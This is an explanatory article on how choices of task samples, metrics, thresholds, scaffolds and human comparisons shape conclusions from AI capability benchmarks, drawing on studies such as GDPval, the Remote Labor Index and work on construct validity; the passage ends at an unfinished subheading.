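# Choosing what to measure in AI: how tasks, metrics and thresholds shape conclusions about capabilities

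## From a question about AI to a number

AI evaluation means testing AI systems to learn what they can do and how reliably they do it. AI developers, government institutes, universities and independent firms all run these tests. Most tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, which evaluators use to compare systems. The public sees the results as numbers, such as a percentage of problems solved, a place in a ranking or a point on a rising curve.

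People use those numbers to answer questions much larger than the tests, such as whether AI progress is speeding up or whether a model can do a day's work. Getting from such a question to a figure like 75% takes a series of decisions, and different, equally reasonable decisions can produce a different answer about the same systems.

### The chain of choices

Suppose the head of a software company wants to know whether AI systems are getting better at programming, and whether the improvement is speeding up or slowing down. The choice of question limits which tests are suitable. A company buying a programming assistant and an agency worried about AI-written malware might both ask how good a system is at programming, but they would need different tests. For this reason, *Best Practice* (2026) has evaluators begin by deciding why they want an evaluation. The guide comes from the International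 Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the European Union, Japan, Britain and the United States.

The next step is to choose the construct, the ability or property that the evaluator wants to measure. "Programming" is too broad to be a construct because it covers writing new software, repairing old software, designing large systems and reviewing a colleague's work. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow terms from the social sciences to describe the narrowing required, from a background concept (the broad set of meanings a word carries) to a systematized concept (an explicit definition tied to things an observer could count). In their example, a researcher studying text that demeans social groups chooses the groups and a definition, then counts particular patterns, such as sentences that equate a group with an animal. The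 evaluator in the invented case settles on "ability to repair faults in existing software, given a user's report". This definition excludes design and review, though the word "programming" will probably still appear in the headline.

The evaluator then needs tasks, and collects 40 fault reports from public software projects. This means deciding which projects and programming languages to include, and how hard and how old the tasks should be. The evaluator also sets the test conditions, such as how long the system may work, what tools it has, whether it can search the internet and how many attempts it gets. Suppose the system gets one attempt, one hour and no internet access. The choice of hosting company is easy to overlook, but the International Network's guide warns that different companies may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities, so the model's name alone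 may not identify what was tested.

The scoring rule, usually called a metric, turns what the system produced into a number. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) describes a metric as a way to count success or failure on each output and summarise those counts over the whole set. In the invented case, a repair succeeds if the project's automated checks pass, and the metric is the share of the 40 tasks repaired. The evaluator could have defined success or summarised the results differently. A human reviewer might reject a repair that passes the checks. And if the evaluator had allowed three attempts at each task, a system with an independent 50% chance of succeeding on each attempt would score 50% by the average attempt but 87.5% if one success in three is enough.

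A threshold is the value of a metric at which a verdict changes. The head of the company decides that the system may work without review once it repairs 80% of the faults, but nothing in the 40 tasks shows that the threshold should be 80%. Pass marks in educational testing raise the same difficulty. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) summarises one standard method, in which judges imagine a barely competent candidate and estimate how likely that candidate would be to get each question right. The pass mark is the sum of these estimates, so it depends on how the judges imagine the candidate.

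The last two steps are the analysis, which means deciding what to compute from the scores (a difference, a ratio, a trend, a margin of error), and the conclusion, which is the sentence other people will repeat. Official guidance follows roughly this order. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces a January 2026 draft from the US standards institute, divides the work into setting objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The International Network's guide puts the interpretation of results outside its scope, so it doesn't tell evaluators how to draw conclusions from scores.

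### One set of results, three headlines

Now suppose that the company tests three releases of an AI system, six months apart, on the same 40 tasks under the same conditions.

| | First release | Second release | Third release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks repaired, out of 40 | 20 | 30 | 35 |
| Score | 50% | 75% | 87.5% |
| Gain over the previous release, in points | – | 25 | 12.5 |
| Error rate | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
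| Average number of tasks per failure | 2 | 4 | 8 |

One journalist looks at the gains in score and writes that progress has slowed by half. Another looks at the error rate and writes that errors are falling at a steady pace, halving every six months. A third divides tasks by failures and writes that reliability is growing exponentially. All three have the arithmetic right and are using the same data, since the error rate is 100% minus the score and the number of tasks per failure is one divided by the error rate.

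Assuming the pattern holds, the journalist who wrote "slowing" and the one who wrote "exponential" would both forecast a score of 93.75% for the fourth release. That is a gain of 6.25 points, another halving of errors, and 16 tasks per failure. The journalists differ over which improvements count as equally large, and whether any scale for AI has equal steps is a hard question.

Each scale also distorts gains near the top of the test, for reasons unrelated to the AI. Gains in points have to shrink there, however fast the system is improving. After the second release only 25 points were left to gain, so a third release could have kept up the earlier pace only with a perfect score. Tasks per failure instead exaggerates small gains. A system that repairs 38 of the 40 gets a figure of 20, and one that repairs 39 gets 40, so one extra task doubles the measured reliability. At 40 out of 40 the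 figure has no finite value.

Adding a threshold produces a fourth headline. With a threshold of 80%, the first two releases fail and the third passes, so AI seems to have suddenly become able to do the job. With a threshold of 90%, all three fail, so AI still appears unable to do it.

Which description the head of the company should believe depends on what happens when a repair fails. If programmers check every repair and redo the bad ones, they redo 50 out of every 100 with the first release, 25 with the second and 12.5 with the third. The second release saves them 25 repairs and the third only another 12.5, so "slowing" is the right description for the company's wage bill. If the system works unattended and each failure takes a service offline, the number of repairs between outages has doubled twice, and "exponential" is closer to what customers notice. A company that can tolerate at most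 one failure in a thousand repairs can't use any of the three releases.

### Observation, measurement and decision

We can sort statements about such results into three kinds. "The third release repaired 35 of these 40 faults, with one attempt at each" is an observation, which anyone with the test logs can check. "AI has become better at repairing software" is a claim about what the observation measures. "We can stop reviewing the repairs" is a decision. Someone could accept the observation but reject the claim about what it measures, or accept both but reject the decision because an outage would ruin the company.

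Drawing a useful conclusion from the observation takes two inferences. One is from the score to the quantity that the test measures. In the statistical guide announced in its *New Report* in February 2026, NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. The third release succeeded on five more of the 40 tasks than the second, and we need no statistics to establish that. But if we treat the 40 tasks as a sample of all such fault reports, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is about 7 points for the score of 75% and about 5 for the score of 87.5%, so the 12.5-point gap is only suggestive. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

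The other inference is from that quantity to what one wants to know. Suppose the evaluator tested ten thousand fault reports and knew the success rate on such reports almost exactly. The head of the company would still not know whether the system can do a programmer's job, which includes asking a confused customer what went wrong and working with last year's design mistakes. Finding that out requires a different kind of evidence, not more fault reports.

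The further a claim goes beyond what was measured, the more evidence it needs. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) considers a hypothetical system that accurately solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Concluding that it can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook requires little further evidence, but concluding that it has reached the mathematical reasoning of a human expert requires much more. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues also warn against dismissing a test because it can't support the broader claim, since it may still be good evidence for the narrower one.

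This is the idea behind construct validity, the degree to which a score supports the conclusion drawn from it about the construct. On this view a test has no validity by itself, because the same 35 out of 40 can strongly support one conclusion and weakly support another. Peh and colleagues, following the psychologist Samuel Messick, describe two main ways the support can fail. A test can leave out part of the construct, as the fault reports leave out design. Or scores can depend on something other than the construct, as they would if the system remembered the published repairs from its training data.

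A dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026 illustrates all of this. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his post and broadly welcomes it. Perplexity, or equivalently "loss", measures how badly a model predicts the next fragment of text after its first stage of training, so lower is better. Pachocki wanted companies to adopt common limits based partly on this figure, and not to cross a limit until they could monitor their models well enough. Anthropic's chief science officer replied within two weeks in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after that first stage. But loss does not reflect gains from the later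 stage, reinforcement learning, in which developers use rewards to train models to solve problems and write code. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), Kaplan's figures show the OpenAI models GPT-4o and o1 with the same loss, about 0.904, but with scores of 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability.

Both pairs of numbers can be right. Equal loss is an observation, but inferring equal capability from it is a claim about measurement, and the index scores are evidence against that claim. Whether to base a limit on loss is a decision that also depends on its consequences. Kaplan worries that companies held to a cap on the first stage of training would put more effort into the second, which might be more dangerous. A measure can be valid enough for forecasting but not for setting a limit. These choices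 matter for laws as well as voluntary limits. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk, and the classification brings extra obligations.

### Where the concern comes from

Psychologists faced this problem first. In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association had to specify what investigators should examine before they publish a test. Some tests had an obvious standard to check against, such as dictation for a multiple-choice spelling test, but tests of anxiety or hostility did not. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) explained how to validate a test without such a standard.

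"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" gives the example of a test, X, that has a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough for anyone who only wants to predict sweating. Claiming that X measures proneness to anxiety requires more evidence, because the test might instead be measuring academic ambition. In the example, further studies show that X correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. X hardly correlates with social class or career aims, which counts against the ambition explanation. Together these results settle the question as far as anything can, though no single one would be enough.

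Cronbach and Meehl also used the thermometer to show that people can come to trust a measure more than the standard that first justified it. People could already feel that some things were hotter than others. The height of a mercury column roughly matched what they felt, but proved more consistent. Physicists eventually developed a theory of moving particles that explained why mercury expands, and people no longer check thermometers by touch. AI evaluation is still at an early stage of this process. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), benchmarks differ from rulers and scales because they indirectly measure abstract constructs that have no definite metric.

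Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought this way of thinking to computer science, where they found that people tend to confuse a construct with its proxy in the data. In one of their cases, a statistical model inferred teaching quality from changes in pupils' test results. It gave a respected New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience a score of 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching quality hardly changes that much in a year, so the scores must have reflected something else too. In another case, health programmes meant for the patients with the greatest needs selected patients by predicted cost. Patients with poor access to care cost less, however ill they are, and only 18% of the patients one such model selected were Black. Jacobs and Wallach point out that even measuring height requires assumptions about shoes, hair and wheelchairs. They treat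 validity as a matter of degree that has to be argued for.

Two years later Raji and colleagues applied the argument to the most prestigious benchmarks in AI. Shared tests had spread through the field from the 1980s for narrow, practical jobs such as speech recognition and translation, where people can check directly whether the test resembles the job. They saw a problem when researchers began to treat the same kind of test as a measure of general ability, using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, for vision and GLUE, a set of language exercises, for understanding language. Raji and colleagues compared this to a *Sesame Street* story in which the monster Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. The museum has a Carrot Room and a Tall Hall, but its door marked "Everything Else" opens onto the outside world. They argued that a finite set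 of tasks can be useful without representing vision or language in general.

Some AI researchers have now taken up the idea of construct validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) presents it as a way out of an "evaluation crisis", provided that researchers apply measurement theory's formal statistical models to their benchmark results as well as using its vocabulary. Psychologists have struggled to meet a similar standard. According to Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, few of them follow Cronbach and Meehl's recommendations, so the construct validity of many popular psychological measures is unknown.

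## Choosing the tasks

A construct such as "ability to do an accountant's work" covers far more tasks than anyone could test, so a benchmark is always a sample. Two evaluators can start from much the same idea, choose different samples and reach very different conclusions about AI's capabilities, as happened in October 2025 with evaluations of paid work.

### From a claim to a sample

To test a claim that AI can do an accountant's work, an evaluator has to decide what that work includes, such as whether it covers tax advice or phoning a client who has lost the receipts. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) advises benchmark builders to define exactly what they are measuring, state what the definition leaves out and score the component skills separately. Where experts disagree about a term like "reasoning", it can help to say what doesn't count, for example repeating a memorised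 answer.

The evaluator then needs a list of tasks to draw from, which statisticians call a sampling frame. Ready-made lists include the US Department of Labor's O\*NET database, which describes the tasks in each occupation, and the 64 job categories on the freelance marketplace Upwork. If the frame omits a kind of task, a larger sample from it will omit that kind too.

Random sampling gives every task on the list a known chance of selection. Stratified sampling does the same within groups, so that no group is left out by chance. Many builders instead use convenience sampling, taking tasks that are already available. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on AIME doesn't predict how well it will handle harder arithmetic.

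The evaluator must also decide how much each task counts. Most benchmarks take a plain average. Jo and Wilson (2026) point out in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* that this treats every question as equally informative about the ability being measured. An item-response model, which estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together, can drop that assumption. It may give two systems with the same percentage of correct answers different ability estimates because they failed on different questions.

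Tasks can also be weighted by price. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on 240 freelance projects. Grok 4 completed 2.1% of them to a professional standard and GPT-5 completed 1.7%, a difference of about one project. But the projects GPT-5 completed had cost a total of $1,180 when people did them, compared with $858 for Grok 4's, so GPT-5 ranks higher when projects are weighted by price.

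Finally, the evaluator should compare the scores with those from other tests to check the claim about what the test measures. If it measures accounting skill, systems that do well on it should also do well on other accounting tests. If it ranks systems in the same order as a general-knowledge quiz, the evaluator has little reason to call it a test of accounting.

### How often builders skip these steps

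Bean and colleagues looked at how many published benchmarks follow this sort of procedure. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, covering 2018 to 2024 for three of the conferences and 2020 to 2024 for the others. A keyword search left 2,189. An AI model screened those down to 522, and 29 expert reviewers chose 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models. The reviewers then answered 21 questions about each paper, covering what it set out to measure, its tasks, its scoring and its claims.

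Of the papers, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning that the term has many possible definitions or no clear one ("harmlessness" is a typical case). Together, these figures imply that only about 41% of the benchmarks had a definition that was both stated and widely agreed. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and the reviewers could count even an author's suggestion that the design better captured what users want.

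The samples were often chosen for convenience. About 12.3% of the benchmarks took tasks only from ready-made data and another 27.0% relied on it partly, while 17.1% chose at least some tasks at random. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% of the papers used error margins or statistical tests to compare models.

These figures describe what authors wrote down, and a benchmark with no stated definition may still measure something useful. The reviewers also had to make judgement calls, and when two of them coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Still, such moderate disagreement could hardly explain gaps this large. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper, which include some of the most influential.

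In their review, Bean and colleagues examine GSM8K, a well-known benchmark of school mathematics word problems. Its builders described what the problems require, wrote new ones and had people check them. Bean and colleagues judge it generally valid as a test of grade-school mathematics. But the builders also offered it as a test of informal reasoning, and the problems mix reading comprehension, logic and arithmetic in unknown proportions, so a model may fail one because it misread the question.

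### Testing whether the labels mean anything

Checking a sample against other tests involves two ideas from psychology. Convergent validity means that measures of the same construct agree. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* gives the example of MATH, FrontierMath, AIME 2024 and MathBench, whose scores should rise and fall together to some degree if all four measure mathematical reasoning. Discriminant validity means that measures of different constructs agree less. Cronbach and Meehl's anxiety test did well on both, because it correlated with an existing anxiety scale and hardly correlated with social class.

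Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied both ideas to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They grouped the benchmarks by the ability or safety property each is meant to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge, bias or refusal (declining harmful requests). They then calculated the rank correlation between each pair of benchmarks, which is 1 if both put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Before the main analysis, they dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four whose results depended heavily on answer formatting.

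Among the ability benchmarks, two reasoning tests tended to rank the models alike, but a reasoning test and a knowledge test often agreed just as closely. Only summarisation gave a different ranking. On this evidence, whether a test is labelled "reasoning" or "knowledge" makes little difference to how it ranks the models.

Desai and colleagues also ran a finer check, using the answers to individual questions. They hid a fifth of the right-or-wrong results for a pair of benchmarks and tried to predict them, once from a single ability score per model and once from a separate score for each benchmark. If knowledge and reasoning were distinct, the separate scores should have predicted noticeably better. Using separate scores raised the AUC (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect prediction) by 0.011 when one benchmark tested knowledge and the other reasoning, and by 0.016 when both tested reasoning.

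Safety benchmarks had the opposite problem. Those labelled "refusal", "safety detection" or "bias" often ranked the models in unrelated or conflicting orders. A word like "bias" may cover several properties that have no reason to go together, so Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the tests are badly made. The method did detect one distinction the benchmarks' builders intended. Models that scored well on refusal tended to score badly on over-refusal, which tests whether a model turns down harmless requests.

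Among the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, having the same format (multiple choice, short answers matched to a key, or free answers marked by an AI) predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as measuring the same construct. So a builder who picks tasks to suit a marking method may also be changing what the test measures.

BBQ, one of the bias tests, shows how a test's label can mislead. In a typical item, the model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons poorly about what the passage supports. BBQ accuracy correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests, so a better score may mean that a model has become better at reasoning without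 becoming less biased. This accuracy score is often the only bias result that companies report for a new commercial model.

These findings do not show that reasoning and knowledge are the same thing. In a school with pupils aged five to sixteen, reading scores and running speed rise together because older children do better at both. The 53 models differ just as widely, with the open ones ranging from half a billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of general ability. Their findings did hold separately for models released before and after October 2024. The study undermines the narrower claim that a higher score on a test labelled "reasoning" shows that a model has improved at reasoning in particular.

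### Two tests that disagree

The school could fix this by comparing children of the same age. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) similarly adjusted AI models' scores for release date. Zhu wanted to know whether "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid work, measure anything that other benchmarks don't. The data came from a public leaderboard, which on 6 July 2026 had scores for 96 model configurations (each a model at a particular effort setting) on all twelve benchmarks in the study, four of them economic.

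One of Zhu's two tests was structural. It used factor analysis, which looks for a small number of hidden quantities that could explain the correlations among scores. If economic ability were distinct, the four economic benchmarks should have grouped on a factor of their own after Zhu controlled for release date. They didn't, because the analysis found only one factor worth keeping under the rule Zhu had set in advance. When Zhu forced it to produce three, the economic benchmarks did group on one of them, but the rule didn't justify keeping three.

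The predictive test left out one economic benchmark at a time and used the other eleven to predict its scores. A simple average of the eleven accounted for 77% of the variation. Using three factors instead raised this to 81%, a larger improvement than chance would explain. This result suggested several abilities, whereas the structural test had suggested only one.

The results are compatible because the tests require patterns of different strength. To count as a factor, a pattern has to be stronger than anything random data would normally produce, which is hard to show with 96 configurations. A much weaker pattern can improve a prediction. But the predictive result gives little support to a separate economic ability. The three factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks, by slightly more on average, and the advantage reversed when Zhu switched from linear prediction methods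 to ones based on decision trees. When Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three also stayed among the predictors. Zhu did not run the harder test of hiding all four at once.

This is a reason for someone choosing between models to look at the separate columns of a leaderboard as well as the overall score. But it doesn't justify claiming that an economic benchmark measures "economic ability" rather than general ability. Zhu recommends running both tests and reporting which one a benchmark has passed.

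### Two samples of paid work

In October 2025 two groups published benchmarks based on paid computer work. On OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), the best model's work matched or beat a professional's on 47.6% of tasks. On the Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the company Scale AI, the best system completed 2.5% of freelance projects. Depending on which one they read, someone could have concluded that AI was close to doing professional work or nowhere near it. Differences between the models tested don't explain the gap, because GPT-5 had a win rate of 39.0% on GDPval but completed only 1.7% of the Remote Labor Index projects.

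| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of tasks | Professionals wrote them, based on their own work | Mostly past projects bought from freelancers |
| Typical work | Reports, spreadsheets and presentations in 44 occupations | Design, 3D models, video, audio and data work in 23 categories |
| Number of tasks | 1,320, of which 220 are public | 240, of which 10 are public |
| Average human time | About 7 hours | 28.9 hours (median 11.5) |
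| Context supplied | Full instructions and files | Full brief and files |
| Success means | An expert prefers the AI's work or calls it a tie | A reasonable client would accept it, and it is at least as good as the professional's |
| Best score, October 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | About 4% |

The two groups used different sampling frames. OpenAI began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Within each sector, it chose the occupations with the largest total wages, provided at least 60% of their tasks were digital. It then hired professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write the tasks. Every occupation supplied at least 30 tasks, so those with the largest total wages don't dominate the test. The Remote Labor Index began with Upwork's 64 categories and excluded any that needed physical work, could not be judged promptly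 or could not be shown in a web browser. That left 43 categories, 23 of which are in the final set.

Task length explains less of the gap than it seems to. On GDPval, models did best on tasks that take a person under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. But the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which covers newer models, reports that success on the Remote Labor Index didn't fall as human time rose. The models still couldn't do some jobs that a skilled person finishes quickly, such as transcribing music, though they finished in minutes some jobs that take a person hours. Models would probably have scored just as poorly on a test made only of the shorter freelance projects.

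The two also don't differ in context, since both give the AI everything it needs. That limits what either can show about ordinary jobs, where finding out what the boss wants is part of the work. Patwardhan and colleagues tested the effect of missing context by cutting their instructions to 42% of the original length on average, leaving out details such as where in the files to find the data, and GPT-5's results got worse.

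GDPval and the Remote Labor Index use different grading rules, but GDPval's isn't clearly the easier one. Its graders had to choose between two pieces of work, so a usable but slightly weaker report counted as a loss. Other experts who reviewed GPT-5's losing work most often judged it acceptable but worse than the human's, and rated only about 29% of it as bad or catastrophic. Since GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, fewer than one in five of its GDPval deliverables were unfit for use. Evaluators found more basic problems on the Remote Labor Index, where one system submitted an eight-second video to a client who had asked for eight minutes. Across the systems tested, 35.7% of deliverables were incomplete and 17.6% included corrupted files.

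That leaves the type of work, which looks like the main reason. GDPval consists largely of research and writing, while most of the freelance projects require visual or audio work. The few successes on the Remote Labor Index fit this explanation, as they included reports, simple images, audio editing and code for charts. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) also note that AI systems were generally weaker at multimedia tasks than at text. They add that the early freelance tests gave the AI only an hour per project and little of the relevant software, so some of the gap came from the test conditions.

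Both scores have risen. GPT-5.2 Pro reached 74% on GDPval by February 2026, when the best result on the Remote Labor Index was still about 4%. By July, Anthropic's Fable 5 had completed 15.8% of the freelance projects, nearly double the next model's 8.3%. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives the figure as 16.1%. Part of that rise came from better tools and larger budgets. Developers have since replaced both record-holding models, so these scores probably understate what AI could do in December 2026. A third-party version of GDPval covers more models, but it only ranks them against one another and doesn't measure how often they match a professional.

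Neither benchmark includes work that involves talking to a client or colleague, and neither places the task inside a company with its own policies and half-finished projects. Mazeika and colleagues say that an AI with a perfect score on their benchmark could still do worse than people at the kinds of remote work it leaves out. Brand and Burnham expect AI to become more useful as it improves on both benchmarks, mostly by doing isolated tasks that people delegate to it.

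### What gets into the sample, and what drops out

Human marking is expensive, so benchmark builders have a reason to prefer tasks that a machine can mark. On GDPval, an expert took more than an hour on average to make a single comparison. Comparing an answer with a key costs almost nothing, and 81.3% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed did this for at least some tasks. Tasks with one correct answer are therefore more common in benchmarks than tasks that call for taste or judgement. Research on benchmarks can be skewed in the same way. Desai and colleagues excluded any benchmark that needed human marking or more than one exchange with the model, so their findings may not apply to those.

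Keeping human markers doesn't remove the problem, because they also need to be able to inspect the work. The Remote Labor Index excluded back-end programming, which runs the parts of a website that users never see, because its evaluators couldn't easily judge it in a browser. This probably lowered the scores, since coding was among the tasks AI did best.

Benchmark builders also often choose tasks for their difficulty. A test that every model passes can't show which is better, so they look for tasks that current models fail. Brand and Burnham describe APEX-Agents, a benchmark of tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law. Its builders used AI to help make the tasks harder. The best score in February 2026 was 30%, although the tasks take a professional only about two hours. Brand and Burnham couldn't tell how much less like normal work the tasks had become as a result. Until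 someone can, the benchmark's scores are more useful for comparing models than for estimating how much of a banker's work AI can do.

Building a benchmark from a model's failures can make the model appear to improve rapidly when it hasn't changed. Suppose a model always solves 700 of 1,000 ordinary tasks, never solves 100 and has an even chance of solving each of the other 200. In a typical run, it will solve about 800. If a builder turns the 200 failures into a benchmark, the model's initial score is zero by construction. But about half of those failures were bad luck, so when the builder runs the same model again, it will solve around 50 of the 200 and score 25%. Its success rate on ordinary tasks is still 80%. A rival with different weaknesses may score even higher on the new benchmark, simply because the builder chose tasks that were hard for another model.

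Contamination inflates scores when the test questions, or close relatives of them, appear in a model's training data. Models tend to do markedly worse on new questions written to resemble GSM8K's, which suggests that some of their success on the original questions came from memory. Bean and colleagues recommend testing for contamination and keeping some questions secret, as the Remote Labor Index does with 230 of its 240 projects. Even if no question leaks, scores can rise faster than the underlying ability, because when many developers compete on one benchmark, they tend to keep the training methods that happen to suit it.

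Web access can leak answers too. About 5% of GDPval's tasks are set on a date that has now passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model tested later can look up what happened.

A benchmark eventually becomes saturated, meaning that the leading systems all score too high for it to distinguish between them. Zhu cites a 2026 study by Akhtar and colleagues that found nearly half of sixty benchmarks saturated, with older ones more likely to be. Evaluators then move on to harder tests, which is sensible for ranking new models, but it means that the benchmarks in use at any moment are mostly ones AI hasn't mastered yet. A reader who looks only at those will always find AI falling short. A saturated benchmark can't show which model is best, but it may still be good evidence that all the leading models can do the tasks on it.

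### A list chosen by an outside criterion

One way to protect against these effects is to choose tasks by a rule unrelated to how AI performs on them. OpenAI did this in part when it picked GDPval's occupations by their total wages. In mathematics, a list of the problems AI has solved doesn't show how much of the subject they make up. An evaluator could instead rank open problems by how often papers mention them, take the top 100 and count how many AI solves over the following year.

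Problems that nobody solves stay on the ranked list, so the evaluator can calculate the share solved as well as the number. The evaluator could also use the same rule to draw up lists for earlier decades and see how fast people solved famous problems without AI.

The same approach can test a claim about the kind of mathematics that AI is good at. For example, if someone suspects that AI mainly finds counterexamples (single cases that prove a conjecture false), the evaluator could compare the share of counterexamples among AI solutions with the share among human solutions to problems chosen by the same rule.

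Ranking problems by mentions favours those that are old, have a well-known name or belong to a field that publishes a great deal. It also favours conjectures that other papers assume, since those papers have to mention them. A hard question that matters to thirty specialists may never make the list. Famous problems attract more effort, and if AI companies aim at them, the share solved in the top 100 could be higher than among open problems in general. The count wouldn't include failed attempts, and it would weight every solved problem equally, whether the solution reshapes a field or settles an isolated puzzle.

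The largest omission is work that doesn't begin with a known problem. Mathematicians also invent concepts, build theories and decide which questions are worth asking, and nobody can mention a question until someone has asked it. If AI solved many more of the 100 problems in a year than people used to, that would be strong evidence that it was speeding up work on famous problems. Testing whether it was speeding up the rest of mathematics as much would require a different sample.

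## Choosing the test conditions and the human comparison

An evaluator who has chosen the tasks still has to decide how the AI will attempt them. A language model on its own only produces text. To repair software, it needs a scaffold (also called a harness), a program that gives the model tools and manages its steps. The evaluator also writes the prompt, sets the reasoning effort (how much working the model does before it answers), limits the number of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) and decides how many attempts to allow. The score reflects all of these choices as well as the model, even when a headline credits the model alone. To compare the score with people's scores, the evaluator must make similar decisions about the people.

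### How much the set-up changes the score

In late 2025, Epoch AI reported that changing only the scaffold changed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from real software projects, by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. Prompts mattered less on a simple multiple-choice science test. One model scored between 74% and 80% across different prompts and settings, about the same spread as repeat runs of a single version of the test. Some of the companies hosting the models cut answers short, and one never received the setting for reasoning effort, so a model performed the same at low, medium and high effort.

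Newer tests mostly find smaller scaffold effects. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three scaffolds: the full products Claude Code and OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model little more than a command line. They also reran combinations unchanged, because a model's results usually vary between runs. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, swapping the scaffold typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning the same scaffold.

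Four of the models also attempted the easier tasks, with these success rates (rounded, and averaged where Liu and Han repeated a run):

| Scaffold | Qwen3.6 | Qwen3.8 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 70% | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 71% | 79% | 82% | 93% |
| OpenCode | 67% | 70% | 84% | 93% |

In eight of the twelve comparisons between two scaffolds, the data rule out a difference of more than 5 points. The clearest exception is Qwen3.8, which did 8 to 9 points worse in OpenCode, apparently because OpenCode doesn't let a model continue an answer that has hit the length limit. But with DeepSeek's model, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks, so no scaffold is best for every model.

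The table also shows how a leaderboard that mixes scaffolds can mislead. Qwen3.8 beats Qwen3.6 in every scaffold, but Qwen3.6 would rank higher if one developer submitted it in mini-SWE-agent and another submitted Qwen3.8 in OpenCode.

These results are compatible with Epoch AI's larger figures, which come from different models and scaffolds. Epoch AI found that scaffolds matter most for weaker models, and Opus 5.5 solves so many of the easier tasks that a better scaffold could add little. Some of the largest differences in other studies probably come from poor connections between scaffold and benchmark. Liu and Han cite one scaffold that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one.

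Changing the scaffold can affect token use much more than accuracy. Vats and Golev (2026) found in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* that one scaffold used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another, while success rates with the same model differed by at most 8 points. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another, with hardly any change in accuracy.

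When the budget is tight, though, a wasteful scaffold also lowers the score. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, limited a model to eight minutes per task and 20,480 tokens of context. The model completed 43 of 169 tasks with a scaffold that kept the full history of the work, and 72 with one that shortened old results and intervened when work stalled.

Extra attempts also raise scores. In the earlier invented example, allowing three attempts at each task raised a system's score from 50% to 87.5%, but real gains are usually smaller because a system's chance of success varies from task to task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI-testing nonprofit METR, describes GPT-5's results on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always solved about a third of these tasks, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.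 If it solved each task in the last group half the time, it would average 50% with one attempt per task but only 62.5% with three.

### One set-up for all models, or the best for each

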